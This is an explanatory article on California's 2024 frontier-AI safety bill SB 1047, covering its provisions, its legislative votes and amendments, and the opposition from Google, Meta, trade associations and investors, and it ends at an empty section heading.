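# Frontier AI companies' positions on California's SB 1047

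## What SB 1047 would have required and how it moved through the legislature

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote it. The bill would have required frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable and expensive general-purpose AI models, to write and publish safety plans, test their models before release and hire outside auditors. It would also have let the state's Attorney General sue developers. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

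The companies that the bill would have regulated lobbied over it openly. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, Anthropic asked for changes, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains AI models, endorsed it. Much of the dispute concerned the wording of particular clauses.

### Origins and sponsors

Senator Scott Wiener published a first outline in September 2023 as SB 294, the Safety in Artificial Intelligence Act. It was an intent bill, which could not advance at that stage of the year and which lawmakers use to collect comments before they write a full text. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023), from his office, described the outline. Frontier companies would disclose which risks they tested for and how they would respond to warning signs, a reviewing body would assess those disclosures, and companies that failed to take appropriate precautions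 would face strong liability. Wiener compared AI with social media, which he believed society had wrongly allowed to spread before anyone evaluated its risks.

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, his office warned of attacks on critical infrastructure, novel biological weapons and cyberattacks. It argued that California had to act because Congress was paralysed and President Biden's executive order on AI might not last. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. KQED's *California lawmakers take on AI regulation with a host of bills* also reports Wiener's complaint that Congress had failed to legislate. A campaign page for the bill, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, acknowledged that existing models lacked the extreme capabilities that concerned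 supporters, but argued that models might have them within the next couple of years.

In California an outside group can sponsor a bill, which means that it helps to develop the proposal and campaigns for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors:

- the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI
- Encode Justice, a youth organisation that works on AI policy
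- Economic Security California Action, which wanted public computing resources and less power for large technology companies

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in machine learning, signed it too and also supported the bill.

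### Which models the bill covered

The enrolled text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final version the California Legislature sent to the governor, applied to a newly trained model only if it was a "covered model". Its training had to use more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, and that computing power had to cost more than $100 million. The developer would make a reasonable estimate of the cost from average cloud-computing prices at the start of training.

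A company could also come under the bill through fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model to change what it does. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Neither definition depended on where a company had its headquarters.

Probably no model then on the market met the first test. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in its June analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), that the most advanced models were at roughly a tenth of the 10^26 threshold. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower figure, 10^25. From 2027, the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), an existing state agency, would have reset both computing thresholds each year by regulation. It could not have changed the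 $100 million floor, which would have risen only with inflation. The committee noted that if computing became cheap enough, a dangerous model could cost less than $100 million to train and fall outside the law until the legislature amended it.

A copy fine-tuned with less computing power than the bill's threshold was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer kept duties towards it. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee its model's safety across so wide a range of changes. It cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. According to OpenAI's guidance, a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. That is one part in 65 million of the original training, while the bill's fine-tuning threshold was nearly a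 third of the computing power that made a model covered. The gap mattered most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because their developers cannot see or stop what others do with the copies.

Read literally, the final clause on fine-tuned derivatives covers only copies whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude the cheap modifications that worried the committee. The drafters may have meant $10 million as the upper limit, but a court would have had to decide.

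### What counted as a critical harm

Every duty in the bill referred to "critical harm". The California Legislature listed four kinds, each of which a covered model or a derivative had to cause or "materially enable":

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it
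- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a human would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

The text gives no number for mass casualties, and the last item leaves room for argument about what is comparable.

The bill also would not have held developers responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or for harm by a larger software system to which the model made no material contribution. An earlier draft had a broader exclusion, which covered any harm that would not have been significantly harder to cause without the model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected that the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree might escape the law,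 since the maker could just as easily have picked up a knife. The later wording focused on information, which Wiener and the sponsors said had been their intent.

### A developer's duties, step by step

Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers such as those that states employ. The developer would also have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. This duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. Early drafts had been less clear on this point, and open-source developers had feared that they would have to build a kill switch into their models.

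The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol (SSP), the plan for managing the model's risks. The SSP had to:

- set out protections that would, if they worked, satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care
- state its requirements precisely enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed them
- describe how the company would test for critical harm, with an account of what others might do to the model after training
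- name the conditions under which the company would shut the model down

The bill would have made senior staff responsible for carrying out the company's safety plan. The company would have had to review the plan every year, publish a copy and send it to the Attorney General. It could have redacted that copy to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, but the Attorney General could have requested the full version. The bill would not have created a licensing system, since companies would not have needed state approval of the plan before training began.

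The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care, which in negligence law means doing what a sensible company would do in the circumstances. The August amendments substituted this standard for "reasonable assurance". A court could have weighed the quality of a developer's SSP, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the plans of companies with similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive, so a company that did as well as its rivals would have had a good argument but could still have been found to fall short.

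Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and to keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. It had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make sure that people could trace the model's actions back to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. The same rules applied to using the model inside the company for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance.

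Further duties continued for as long as the model remained in use:

- *Audits.* From 1 January 2026 the developer had to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, and to publish the report with permitted redactions. GovOps had until 1 January 2027 to issue binding rules for auditors, so the first audits could have taken place without them.
- *Signed statements.* Within 30 days of first use or release, and each year afterwards, the chief technology officer or a more senior officer had to sign a statement of compliance for the Attorney General. It had to include an assessment of the harms the model might cause and of the risk that the SSP would prove insufficient.
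- *Incident reports.* The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General, counted from when it learned of the incident or had good reason to believe in one. Theft of the model's parameters counted, as did a critical failure of controls or a model's acting on its own outside a user's request, provided that the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

### Employees and cloud providers

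The whistleblower clauses would have reached further than the rest of the bill. They barred developers from stopping or punishing employees who went to the Attorney General or the state Labor Commissioner with reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the safety rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reports about such a risk were protected even if the model was too small for the bill's other rules to cover, and even if the company had broken no law. "Employees" included contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. Companies would also have had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and give the person who complained a monthly update.

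The bill would also have required cloud providers to check their customers, much as banks check new ones. This requirement would have applied to anyone operating a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations, and longer in practice because no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the provider would have had to establish who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computing for, and assess whether it meant to train such a model. The provider would also have had to keep the records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's training or operation of models.

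### Enforcement and penalties

The Attorney General would have enforced the bill through civil lawsuits. Private citizens would have had no general right to sue under it, although an employee who suffered retaliation could have asked a court for protection.

Developers could have been fined only for violations on or after 1 January 2026 that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that created an imminent risk or threat to public safety. A developer that published its SSP late, with no such consequence, would not have faced this fine. The bill set no similar condition on injunctive relief (a court order to do something or to stop doing it), so the Attorney General could still have asked a judge to step in before any harm occurred. Enforcement before harm became one of the main points of dispute with the companies.

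The bill would have capped fines at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for any later one, based on average cloud prices at the time of training. A developer that spent $100 million on computing power, in effect the minimum for a model to fall under the bill, would have faced a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one. For a $1 billion training run, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million.

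The June version had applied the same percentages to a broader base, the whole cost of developing the model except labour. If the developer in the first example had spent another $50 million on data and equipment, which the final text excluded, the June formula would have allowed fines of $15 million and $45 million.

A first fine of $10 million would equal 2 percent of the damage from a $500 million critical harm. The Attorney General could also seek monetary and punitive damages, which the bill did not cap. The bill would have voided any contract clause that shifted a developer's liability under it to customers. Courts could also look past a corporate structure that affiliated companies had designed to avoid paying. Cloud providers and auditors would have faced smaller fines, of up to $50,000 for a cloud provider's first violation and up to $10 million in total for related violations.

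A nine-member Board of Frontier Models within GovOps would have approved the agency's regulations and guidance. The governor would have appointed five members, including one from the open-source community and one from the AI industry, and legislative leaders would have appointed the other four. No member could hold a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public cloud-computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, but only if a later state budget paid for the work.

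### Passage through the legislature

The bill met almost no resistance in the Senate in the spring but considerably more in the Assembly by August. The dates and votes below come from *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a page on the legislation-tracking site FastDemocracy.

| Date in 2024 | Stage | Ayes–noes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
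| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Full Senate, on the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |

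The vote totals in the table match the official record. Wiener's office announced slightly different totals at the time, 49–15 for the Assembly in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and 29–9 for the Senate in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August. In June the privacy committee removed a "limited duty exemption", which had let a developer avoid most of the bill's requirements by certifying before training that its model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, had called this a catch-22, because a company could not know what a model was able to do without training it, and could not train it until it knew. This was a fair criticism of the exemption, but the committee's remedy was not the one industry wanted, because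 it left every developer of a covered model with the full set of duties. The committee also made outside audits compulsory, with the start date then set for 2028.

The Chamber also called the requirements vague and perhaps technically infeasible, and argued that responsibility for misuse belonged to the person who intended the harm. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, feared that the bill would entrench the largest companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the requirements were "not onerous" and that the $100 million floor excluded start-ups. The committee's register of positions for the June hearing lists dozens of names, mostly advocacy groups and small AI firms in support and business associations in opposition. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them. They sent letters on the bill later in the summer, OpenAI only after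 the Appropriations Committee had passed it on 15 August with changes that the Los Angeles Times (2024) described as an effort to make it more palatable to Silicon Valley.

### The promises that companies had already made

Both sides cited voluntary commitments in their arguments. In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised at the White House to have people inside and outside the company test their models for security risks before release, to share information about risks with governments and one another, to protect unreleased model parameters from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do.

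Sixteen companies, again including those four, went further at an international summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the day the California Senate first passed SB 1047. They agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, which each company would set for itself. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Wiener made the large labs' existing safety promises central to his case for the bill. Industry Insider quoted him as asking only for "the safety evaluations that these large labs have already committed to perform". After the Assembly vote, his office said the bill "codifies commitments", and LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's* described its purpose the same way.

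The description is fair for much of the text. Testing before release, protection of model parameters and a published safety plan all have close counterparts in the White House and Seoul commitments, and the Seoul commitment not to deploy a model above an intolerable level of risk resembles the bill's ban on release. The bill's enforcement provisions have no counterpart, because neither set of commitments exposed a company to fines or damages, or required an annual audit of legal compliance, a signed statement to a state official or an incident report within 72 hours. The Seoul commitments also let each company decide for itself how much risk was too much, a decision that a California court could have overruled under SB 1047.

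## Google's and Meta's letters of opposition

Google and Meta had both signed the White House and Seoul commitments, but in the summer of 2024 both wrote to California lawmakers to oppose SB 1047. Meta focused on open-weight models, which it released more freely than its main competitors. Google warned about the bill's effect on California as a place to build and sell AI. Microsoft also sent a letter, though it described itself as neutral. Trade associations had already been objecting to individual clauses for months.

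### Meta's letter

Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president and deputy chief privacy officer, sent Senator Wiener a five-page letter in June 2024. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* described the letter as Meta's first public attack on AI regulation at the state level. Meta said it shared Wiener's goal of developing the most capable models safely, but that the lawmakers "fundamentally misunderstand" the technology.

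Sherman objected to the bill's safety testing requirements because no benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) yet existed for them. Industry and governments were still working out which ones to use, so Sherman accused Wiener of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist".

Sherman was largely right on the facts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, published draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models only in July and had not finalized it when the legislature voted. But under the June text, each developer would have chosen its own tests and explained why they gave "reasonable assurance" against critical harm. The bill did not require a model to reach a particular benchmark score. The risk for Meta was that, without an accepted standard, a court might decide after a disaster that it had chosen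 its tests badly.

When Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, raised the same complaint in August, Wiener (2024) pointed to the NIST draft and the Seoul commitments, and argued that legislators who waited for completely clear standards would never pass a law. Meta had signed the Seoul commitments a month before Sherman's letter, so it had already promised to measure its models against thresholds of some kind.

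The testing requirement might also have created more new work for Meta than for its rivals. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, a blog post defending the bill, listed tests by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that already came close to the requirements, and named Meta as the exception among the big companies.

Sherman's other main complaint was that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". (Most participants in the dispute used "open source" to mean open-weight models.) Meta's open-weight Llama models had passed 300 million downloads by August, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. Sherman argued that the bill would discourage such releases, and that small businesses, few of which could afford to train their own models, would then lose "a key avenue" for competing with large ones.

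Wiener replied on the day of the letter: "It doesn't cover startups. It doesn't ban open sourcing." Both statements were accurate, but neither addressed Sherman's argument, which was about start-ups as users of Llama. Even a start-up with no duties under the bill would lose something if Meta stopped giving away its best models.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, put the point more dramatically, asking in June whether the bill would end California's technology industry. He also predicted that "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die" (Garrison Lovely, *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, 2024). For that to happen, Meta would have had to stop releasing large models, and start-ups would have had to find the smaller ones useless. The bill did not cover any Llama model that Meta had released by then, so start-ups could have kept using those even if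 the bill became law.

Meta also had commercial reasons to release its models openly. When it published Llama 3.1 in July, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had saved billions of dollars by publishing its data-centre designs, because suppliers then standardised on them. He added that Meta had benefited from outside work on its free software tools. A law that discouraged open releases would have hurt Meta's strategy as well as the small firms mentioned in its letter.

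### Google's letter and Microsoft's preference for a national law

Press reports include much less of Google's letter than of Meta's. The Markup quotes the letter's central claim, that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment".

The claim is weak as it applies to development. A company's duties depended on whether it did business in California, not on where it trained its models. Google could have moved every researcher to another state and still owed the same safety plan. To avoid that duty, it would have had to give up its customers in California, which Wiener called the fifth largest economy in the world. Wiener also recalled that technology companies had predicted an exodus before California passed its privacy law in 2018, and that none followed. One precedent from a different field is weak evidence, but it at least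 gave Google's opponents an example to cite.

The warning about deployment deserves more weight, since a company that is unsure of its legal position can delay a product or keep it out of one market. Lofgren gave an example in her letter to Wiener, which the House Science Committee Democrats published and which prompted his August reply. Meta had recently decided not to release advanced multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, in Europe because of the rules there. The example shows that a large developer will forgo a rich market for a time. It is less useful for predicting what would happen in California, because European regulation covers much more than catastrophic harm and because Meta, which made the decision, opposed the bill.

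Google had less at stake than Meta over open weights. It had openly released influential work, including BERT, a 2018 language model that helped lead to later chatbots. But it ran its largest models on its own computers and sold access to them, so it could monitor how customers used the models and shut them down. The shutdown rule therefore required little that Google could not already do.

Microsoft took a softer position than Google and Meta. The Markup lists all three among the companies that sent lawmakers lengthy letters, but a Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral and would prefer a national law. Lovely mentions no specific amendments requested by Microsoft. GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, hosted a public meeting where Wiener faced critics from the open-source community. Wiener later told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that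 GitHub and Anthropic had engaged in good faith.

BSA, a trade association for business software companies, may have taken a firmer position on Microsoft's behalf. In June it registered its position on the bill as "oppose unless amended". BSA named Microsoft as a member in a 2025 letter about the later bill SB 53.

The preference for a national law was defensible in principle, but in practice a company that asked California to wait for Congress was asking for no binding rules in the near future. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who doubted that the bill's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, also expressed a preference for a national law in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, but he saw little prospect that a gridlocked Congress would act.

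### Why open weights were difficult to regulate

Critics of the bill drew a chain of reasoning from the way open-weight models work:

1. Anyone can download the model and alter it. Developers train their models to refuse help with bomb-making or cyberattacks, and cheap fine-tuning can remove those refusals.
2. The developer cannot follow what happens to the copies, and it cannot recall them.
3. The bill would have made the developer answer for the risks of altered copies as well as of the original.
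4. A cautious developer would therefore keep its largest models to itself.

Few people disputed the first two steps. Lemley considered it "essentially impossible" for an open-source developer to track changes to its model. The Assembly's privacy committee also had doubts about making the original developer vouch for altered copies. The third step depended on the bill's wording, which changed during the spring, and the fourth depended on how company lawyers would read the bill.

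*A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, published in July in the newsletter Understanding AI, gave the fullest version of the argument. By then Meta had released the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters. Its training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 38 percent of the bill's threshold. The newsletter put the cost of 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million, which implies about $38 million for this model. The model was below the bill's compute and cost thresholds, but a successor trained with three times as much computing power would have exceeded both.

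How much that mattered depended on the price of computing. The newsletter pointed out that as computing became cheaper, developers could train more capable models for less than $100 million, and the bill might then apply to no one. If costs instead rose into the billions, Meta might decide for its own reasons to stop giving away its best models. Open-source supporters feared the outcome in between, a market in which the strongest models were all proprietary and the free ones were much weaker.

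The newsletter also raised the problem of technologies with both good and bad uses. A truck full of fertiliser and diesel fuel can serve as a bomb, yet no one expects a truck maker to certify that this will never happen. A language model that finds security holes for attackers can also find them for defenders, and the defensive use might matter more. After a cyberattack that cost over $500 million, Meta could have argued that its model's benefits had made the risk reasonable, since courts often weigh benefits when they decide what was reasonable. But Meta's lawyers could not have promised that this argument would succeed, and the newsletter expected them to advise against release.

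Some supporters accepted this result. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, told the newsletter that any release the bill stopped should not have happened. Bengio (2024), a lifelong advocate of open source, wrote in *Fortune* that openness was not an end in itself and not good in every circumstance. Both sides can use the second step of the critics' argument. A developer that cannot recall a model will find it hard to guarantee the model's safety, but it will also be unable to correct a mistake once the weights are public.

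Business groups replied that openness improved safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Governor Newsom in August that access to model weights allowed outsiders to find flaws quickly and patch them. This helps people who want a safe model, but it does little against someone who has downloaded a copy to misuse it and has no reason to install the patch.

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted to The Markup that if the bill passed, open models from abroad, probably China, would overtake American ones within a year. Chinese developers already held three of the top six places among open models, according to a ranking method Stoica had helped devise. They had reached those positions with no such law in force in California, so regulation could at most have been one of several causes of their success.

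### What the amendments before July changed

The shutdown rule, with its supposed kill switch, alarmed open-source developers most. In May, Wiener (2024), in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, assured them that the duty ended once a model left its developer's possession. He also described the rule as friendlier to open developers than to closed ones, because a company that released its model openly would have to be able to shut down fewer copies.

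The bill's wording at that stage did not make this clear. The June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces the earlier definition, which extended to copies held by the developer "or a person that operates a computing cluster". On their own, those words could have covered a start-up's copy of Llama on rented cloud computers. A separate sentence exempted models that a developer had released under a general licence, without choosing or negotiating with each user. The California Chamber of Commerce said, with some justification, that the exceptions were unnecessarily difficult to interpret.

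The June amendments limited the shutdown requirement to copies that the developer controlled. The committee explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran the model, rather than into the model itself. After the amendments, opponents continued to claim, wrongly, that the bill required a kill switch in every downloaded copy.

The amendments also changed how much fine-tuning by another party would shift responsibility away from a model's original developer. Wiener had promised this at a town hall. Transformer's *Wiener* reports that he said developers would not be liable for a model that another party had significantly fine-tuned. In the earlier text, the threshold was 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original model. The June text replaced this with a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 operations.

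Under the old rule, someone who fine-tuned a model would have taken over responsibility for it after using 25 percent of the original computing power. The new rule raised that threshold to 30 percent for a model at the bill's minimum size of 10^26 operations, which was slightly worse for the original developer. For a model ten times larger, it lowered the threshold to 3 percent, which was much better for the developer. On 1 July, Wiener (2024) responded to criticism from investors by citing the fine-tuning rule and the $100 million floor as proof that the bill would not burden start-ups.

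However, the fine-tuning rule did little about the danger that worried Meta. By the newsletter's estimate, 3 × 10^25 operations of computing would have cost about $30 million, far more than anyone needs to spend to remove a model's refusals. So the original developer would have kept its duties towards copies altered in this way.

The June text made the position of open-weight developers harder in one respect. The previous version had exempted derivative models from most of the bill's requirements. The committee noticed that a company could exploit this by copying its own model to another machine and calling the copy a derivative. To close the loophole, the committee extended the duty to install safeguards and the ban on releasing dangerous models to derivatives. Some duties, such as shutdown and incident reporting, applied only to copies that the developer controlled.

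Supporters sometimes overlooked the difference between the duties of a model's original developer and those of people who later retrained it. Astral Codex Ten reassured its readers that once Meta had tested a large new Llama model, other people could retrain it as they liked without further tests. This was true for people who stayed below the fine-tuning threshold, but Meta would still have had to consider before release what others might do with the model.

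Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, wrote to Wiener on 8 August with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, two organisations that work on open models. Mozilla (2024) thanked Wiener's staff for listening and praised the plan for a public computing cluster, but the three signatories found the bill harmful to open source. They compared an AI developer to the maker of a word processor, who cannot give assurances that no customer will type a ransom note. They objected in particular to the duty to name tests that would provide reasonable assurance about derivatives, and to the definition of reasonable assurance, which made clear only that it did not mean certainty. They also wanted a wider definition of open source, because many developers attach legal or technical restrictions to models they otherwise give away.

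None of the three was likely to train a covered model soon, so their letter is better evidence than Meta's that the worry went beyond one company's interests. The August amendments replaced the phrase "reasonable assurance", but the duties concerning derivative models remained in the final text.

### Wiener's and Lessig's answers on liability

Wiener argued that critics had misjudged the existing law. As the May open letter explained, the California Civil Code already requires everyone, including AI developers, to take reasonable care not to cause death, injury or property damage. Anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, whatever the model's size. Wiener had also rejected a proposal for automatic liability, which would have made developers pay for any damage, however careful they had been.

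Meta already faced some legal risk when it released models in 2024. The bill would have changed that risk by letting the Attorney General seek fines and by giving developers duties that applied before any injury occurred. Wiener expected the bill to make existing law clearer by spelling out what care meant for AI. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who spoke after Wiener at an event in July, said it would be hard to know exactly how to comply.

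Wiener also told developers that if they tested a model and found no sign of extremely hazardous capabilities, they were "in the clear". The bill contained no such guarantee. A court would have asked whether the tests had been rigorous enough, including whether they had adequately accounted for later modifications to the model. A developer with good tests and reassuring results would have had a strong defence, but could not have known before release that it would succeed.

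In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (2024), the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig went further than Wiener and called the open-source objection simply wrong. Several members of Congress had written that the bill would hold the original developer liable when someone misused its model. Lessig answered that misuse alone created no liability, and that the developer had to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of mass casualties or enormous damage. He could think of no other American industry that was free to ignore such risks without a statutory exemption. Open-source licences often disclaim responsibility for economic losses, but in Lessig's view a licence could not cancel the duty of care that tort law imposes on everyone.

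Lessig had the stronger argument on liability. Meta had warned that the bill would make developers liable for every way others might use their code, but it did not. Meta would not have been liable just because someone else used its model to commit a crime. The Attorney General would also have had to show that Meta had failed to take reasonable care and that its model had caused or materially enabled the harm.

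But Meta's prediction about incentives does not depend on automatic liability. A company decides whether to release a model years before any court rules on what reasonable care required, and it cannot withdraw open weights once they are released. Some companies would have withheld models that a court would later have found acceptable. It is impossible to say how many, because the bill never took effect and courts had not tested how the duty of care applied to AI models.

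Lessig's defence of the shutdown rule is less convincing. He compared it to a rule that electrical grids must have circuit breakers, and argued that businesses would be more willing to build on a model that someone could shut down in an emergency, because they might be liable for the harm it did. But he also stressed, correctly, that the duty covered only copies under the developer's control, so it would not have required Meta to be able to shut down a copy of an open-weight model that a business ran itself.

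### The trade associations' letters

The trade associations' letters contain much of the detailed criticism that is missing from the quotations of Google's and Meta's letters. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce signed the two longest on behalf of a coalition. The first, published by the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 26 March with eight signatories. The second, published by the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), is dated 8 May and has ten.

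TechNet, a lobbying group for technology companies, signed both letters. According to Lovely, its members included Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Meta therefore helped sustain an organisation that opposed the bill from its early hearings, months before either company sent its own letter. Membership does not show that a company agreed with everything in the coalition's letters, since Anthropic was also a member and took a different position on the bill.

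Meta had another ally in the AI Alliance, which it had launched with IBM. The Alliance's founding members and collaborators included universities, NASA and Hugging Face. It first raised concerns about open-source development in May and later supported a veto.

The coalition went through the bill provision by provision. Several of its complaints led to changes, or at least preceded them:

| Provision | The coalition's objection in March and May | The text after the June amendments |
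|---|---|---|
| Which models count | A clause on models with "similar" performance was unclear, and size is a poor measure of risk | No clause on similar performance; a $100 million floor; size still decisive |
| Outside guidance | Developers had to "incorporate" standards that did not yet exist | Developers had to "consider" applicable guidance |
| Full shutdown | The duty would impede open-source releases | Only copies under the developer's control |
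| Incident reports | "Unsafe" behaviour had no definition, and developers would have to monitor every later use | Only incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm; among derivatives, only those under the developer's control |
| Cloud providers | They had to collect personal data and guess whether a customer meant to "deploy" a covered model | The checks remained, but concerned plans to "train" a covered model |
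| New state regulator | Its standards might conflict with federal ones, and secret company information might leak | The regulator remained, under a new supervisory board |
| Fines | 10 and 30 percent of development costs were too harsh | The percentages remained |

The April amendments replaced a compulsory pre-training "positive safety determination" with the optional limited duty exemption. In its May letter, the coalition dismissed this change as "a distinction without a difference", because the test for the exemption repeated the old definition and a developer that could not meet it faced the same duties as before.

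In both letters, the coalition relied heavily on the argument that President Biden's executive order and NIST's work already dealt with AI safety, and that California would only add confusion. This argument looks weak in retrospect, since the order lasted only ten months after the March letter. In May, the coalition also asked that developers keep sensitive documents themselves instead of filing them with the state.

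The coalition repeated some of its objections in August with little regard for the amendments. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, which the coalition sent to Assembly members shortly before their vote, still objected that cloud providers had to predict whether a customer meant to "deploy" a covered model, though the June text had replaced "deploy" with "train". It also warned that developers would be "automatically liable" for harm from products that others built on their models, and compared developers to engine makers who had to guarantee that no one would ever build a dangerous car. Under the bill, as under ordinary negligence law, liability depended on whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

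In the same document, the Chamber raised a harder case, in which a developer leaves data about chemical and biological weapons out of its training and someone else fine-tunes the open model on that data. The Chamber asked whether a developer could ever reasonably release a model if it could not rule out such an act. The answer must sometimes be yes, because a standard of reasonable care does not require a developer to rule out every possible misuse. But the bill left the courts to decide how far the first developer should have foreseen the fine-tuning and how much its model contributed to any resulting weapon, which created serious uncertainty for a company about to release a model.

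The Chamber also claimed that the definition of critical harm was broad enough to cover automated phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords. The lobbying group Chamber of Progress had circulated a similar example in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, in which a hacker who writes poor English asks a chatbot for a professional-sounding email and uses it to break into a wastewater plant. Phishing alone would not have met the definition's high threshold of damage, and a well-written email would hardly have counted as the precise instructions that the final text required.

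Chamber of Progress also argued that computer code is speech and that the bill restrained it before publication, which the First Amendment rarely allows. Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court considered the question. On 27 August the group joined seven others in a letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, which argued that some of the bill's requirements went beyond even the European Union's AI Act.

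After the bill passed, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom on 6 September to veto it. The Chamber again said the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees" and imposed liability "regardless of culpability". By then the bill's standard was reasonable care, which is a test of culpability.

### Little comment on whistleblower protection

The Markup noted that Google, Meta and Microsoft, in their long letters, hardly mentioned the bill's protections for employees who reported dangers. Google declined to comment on the protections, and Meta declined to make Kevin McKinley, who led its California public policy work, available to discuss them.

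The companies may have said little about the whistleblower clauses because these would have burdened them much less than the duties on testing and release, or because a public campaign against whistleblowers would have looked bad. The trade associations made only an administrative objection in May, complaining that the bill did not say when a company could stop sending monthly updates to an employee who had raised a concern internally.

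## The campaign by investors

Google, Meta and the trade associations put most of their objections in letters to legislators. From May 2024, the loudest public opposition came from venture capital firms, which profit when the young companies they invest in grow. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) managed more than $35 billion in committed capital. Y Combinator, a San Francisco startup incubator, had backed Airbnb, Dropbox and DoorDash. Neither firm trained large AI models, so neither would have had to write a safety plan.

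### How investors came to lead the opposition

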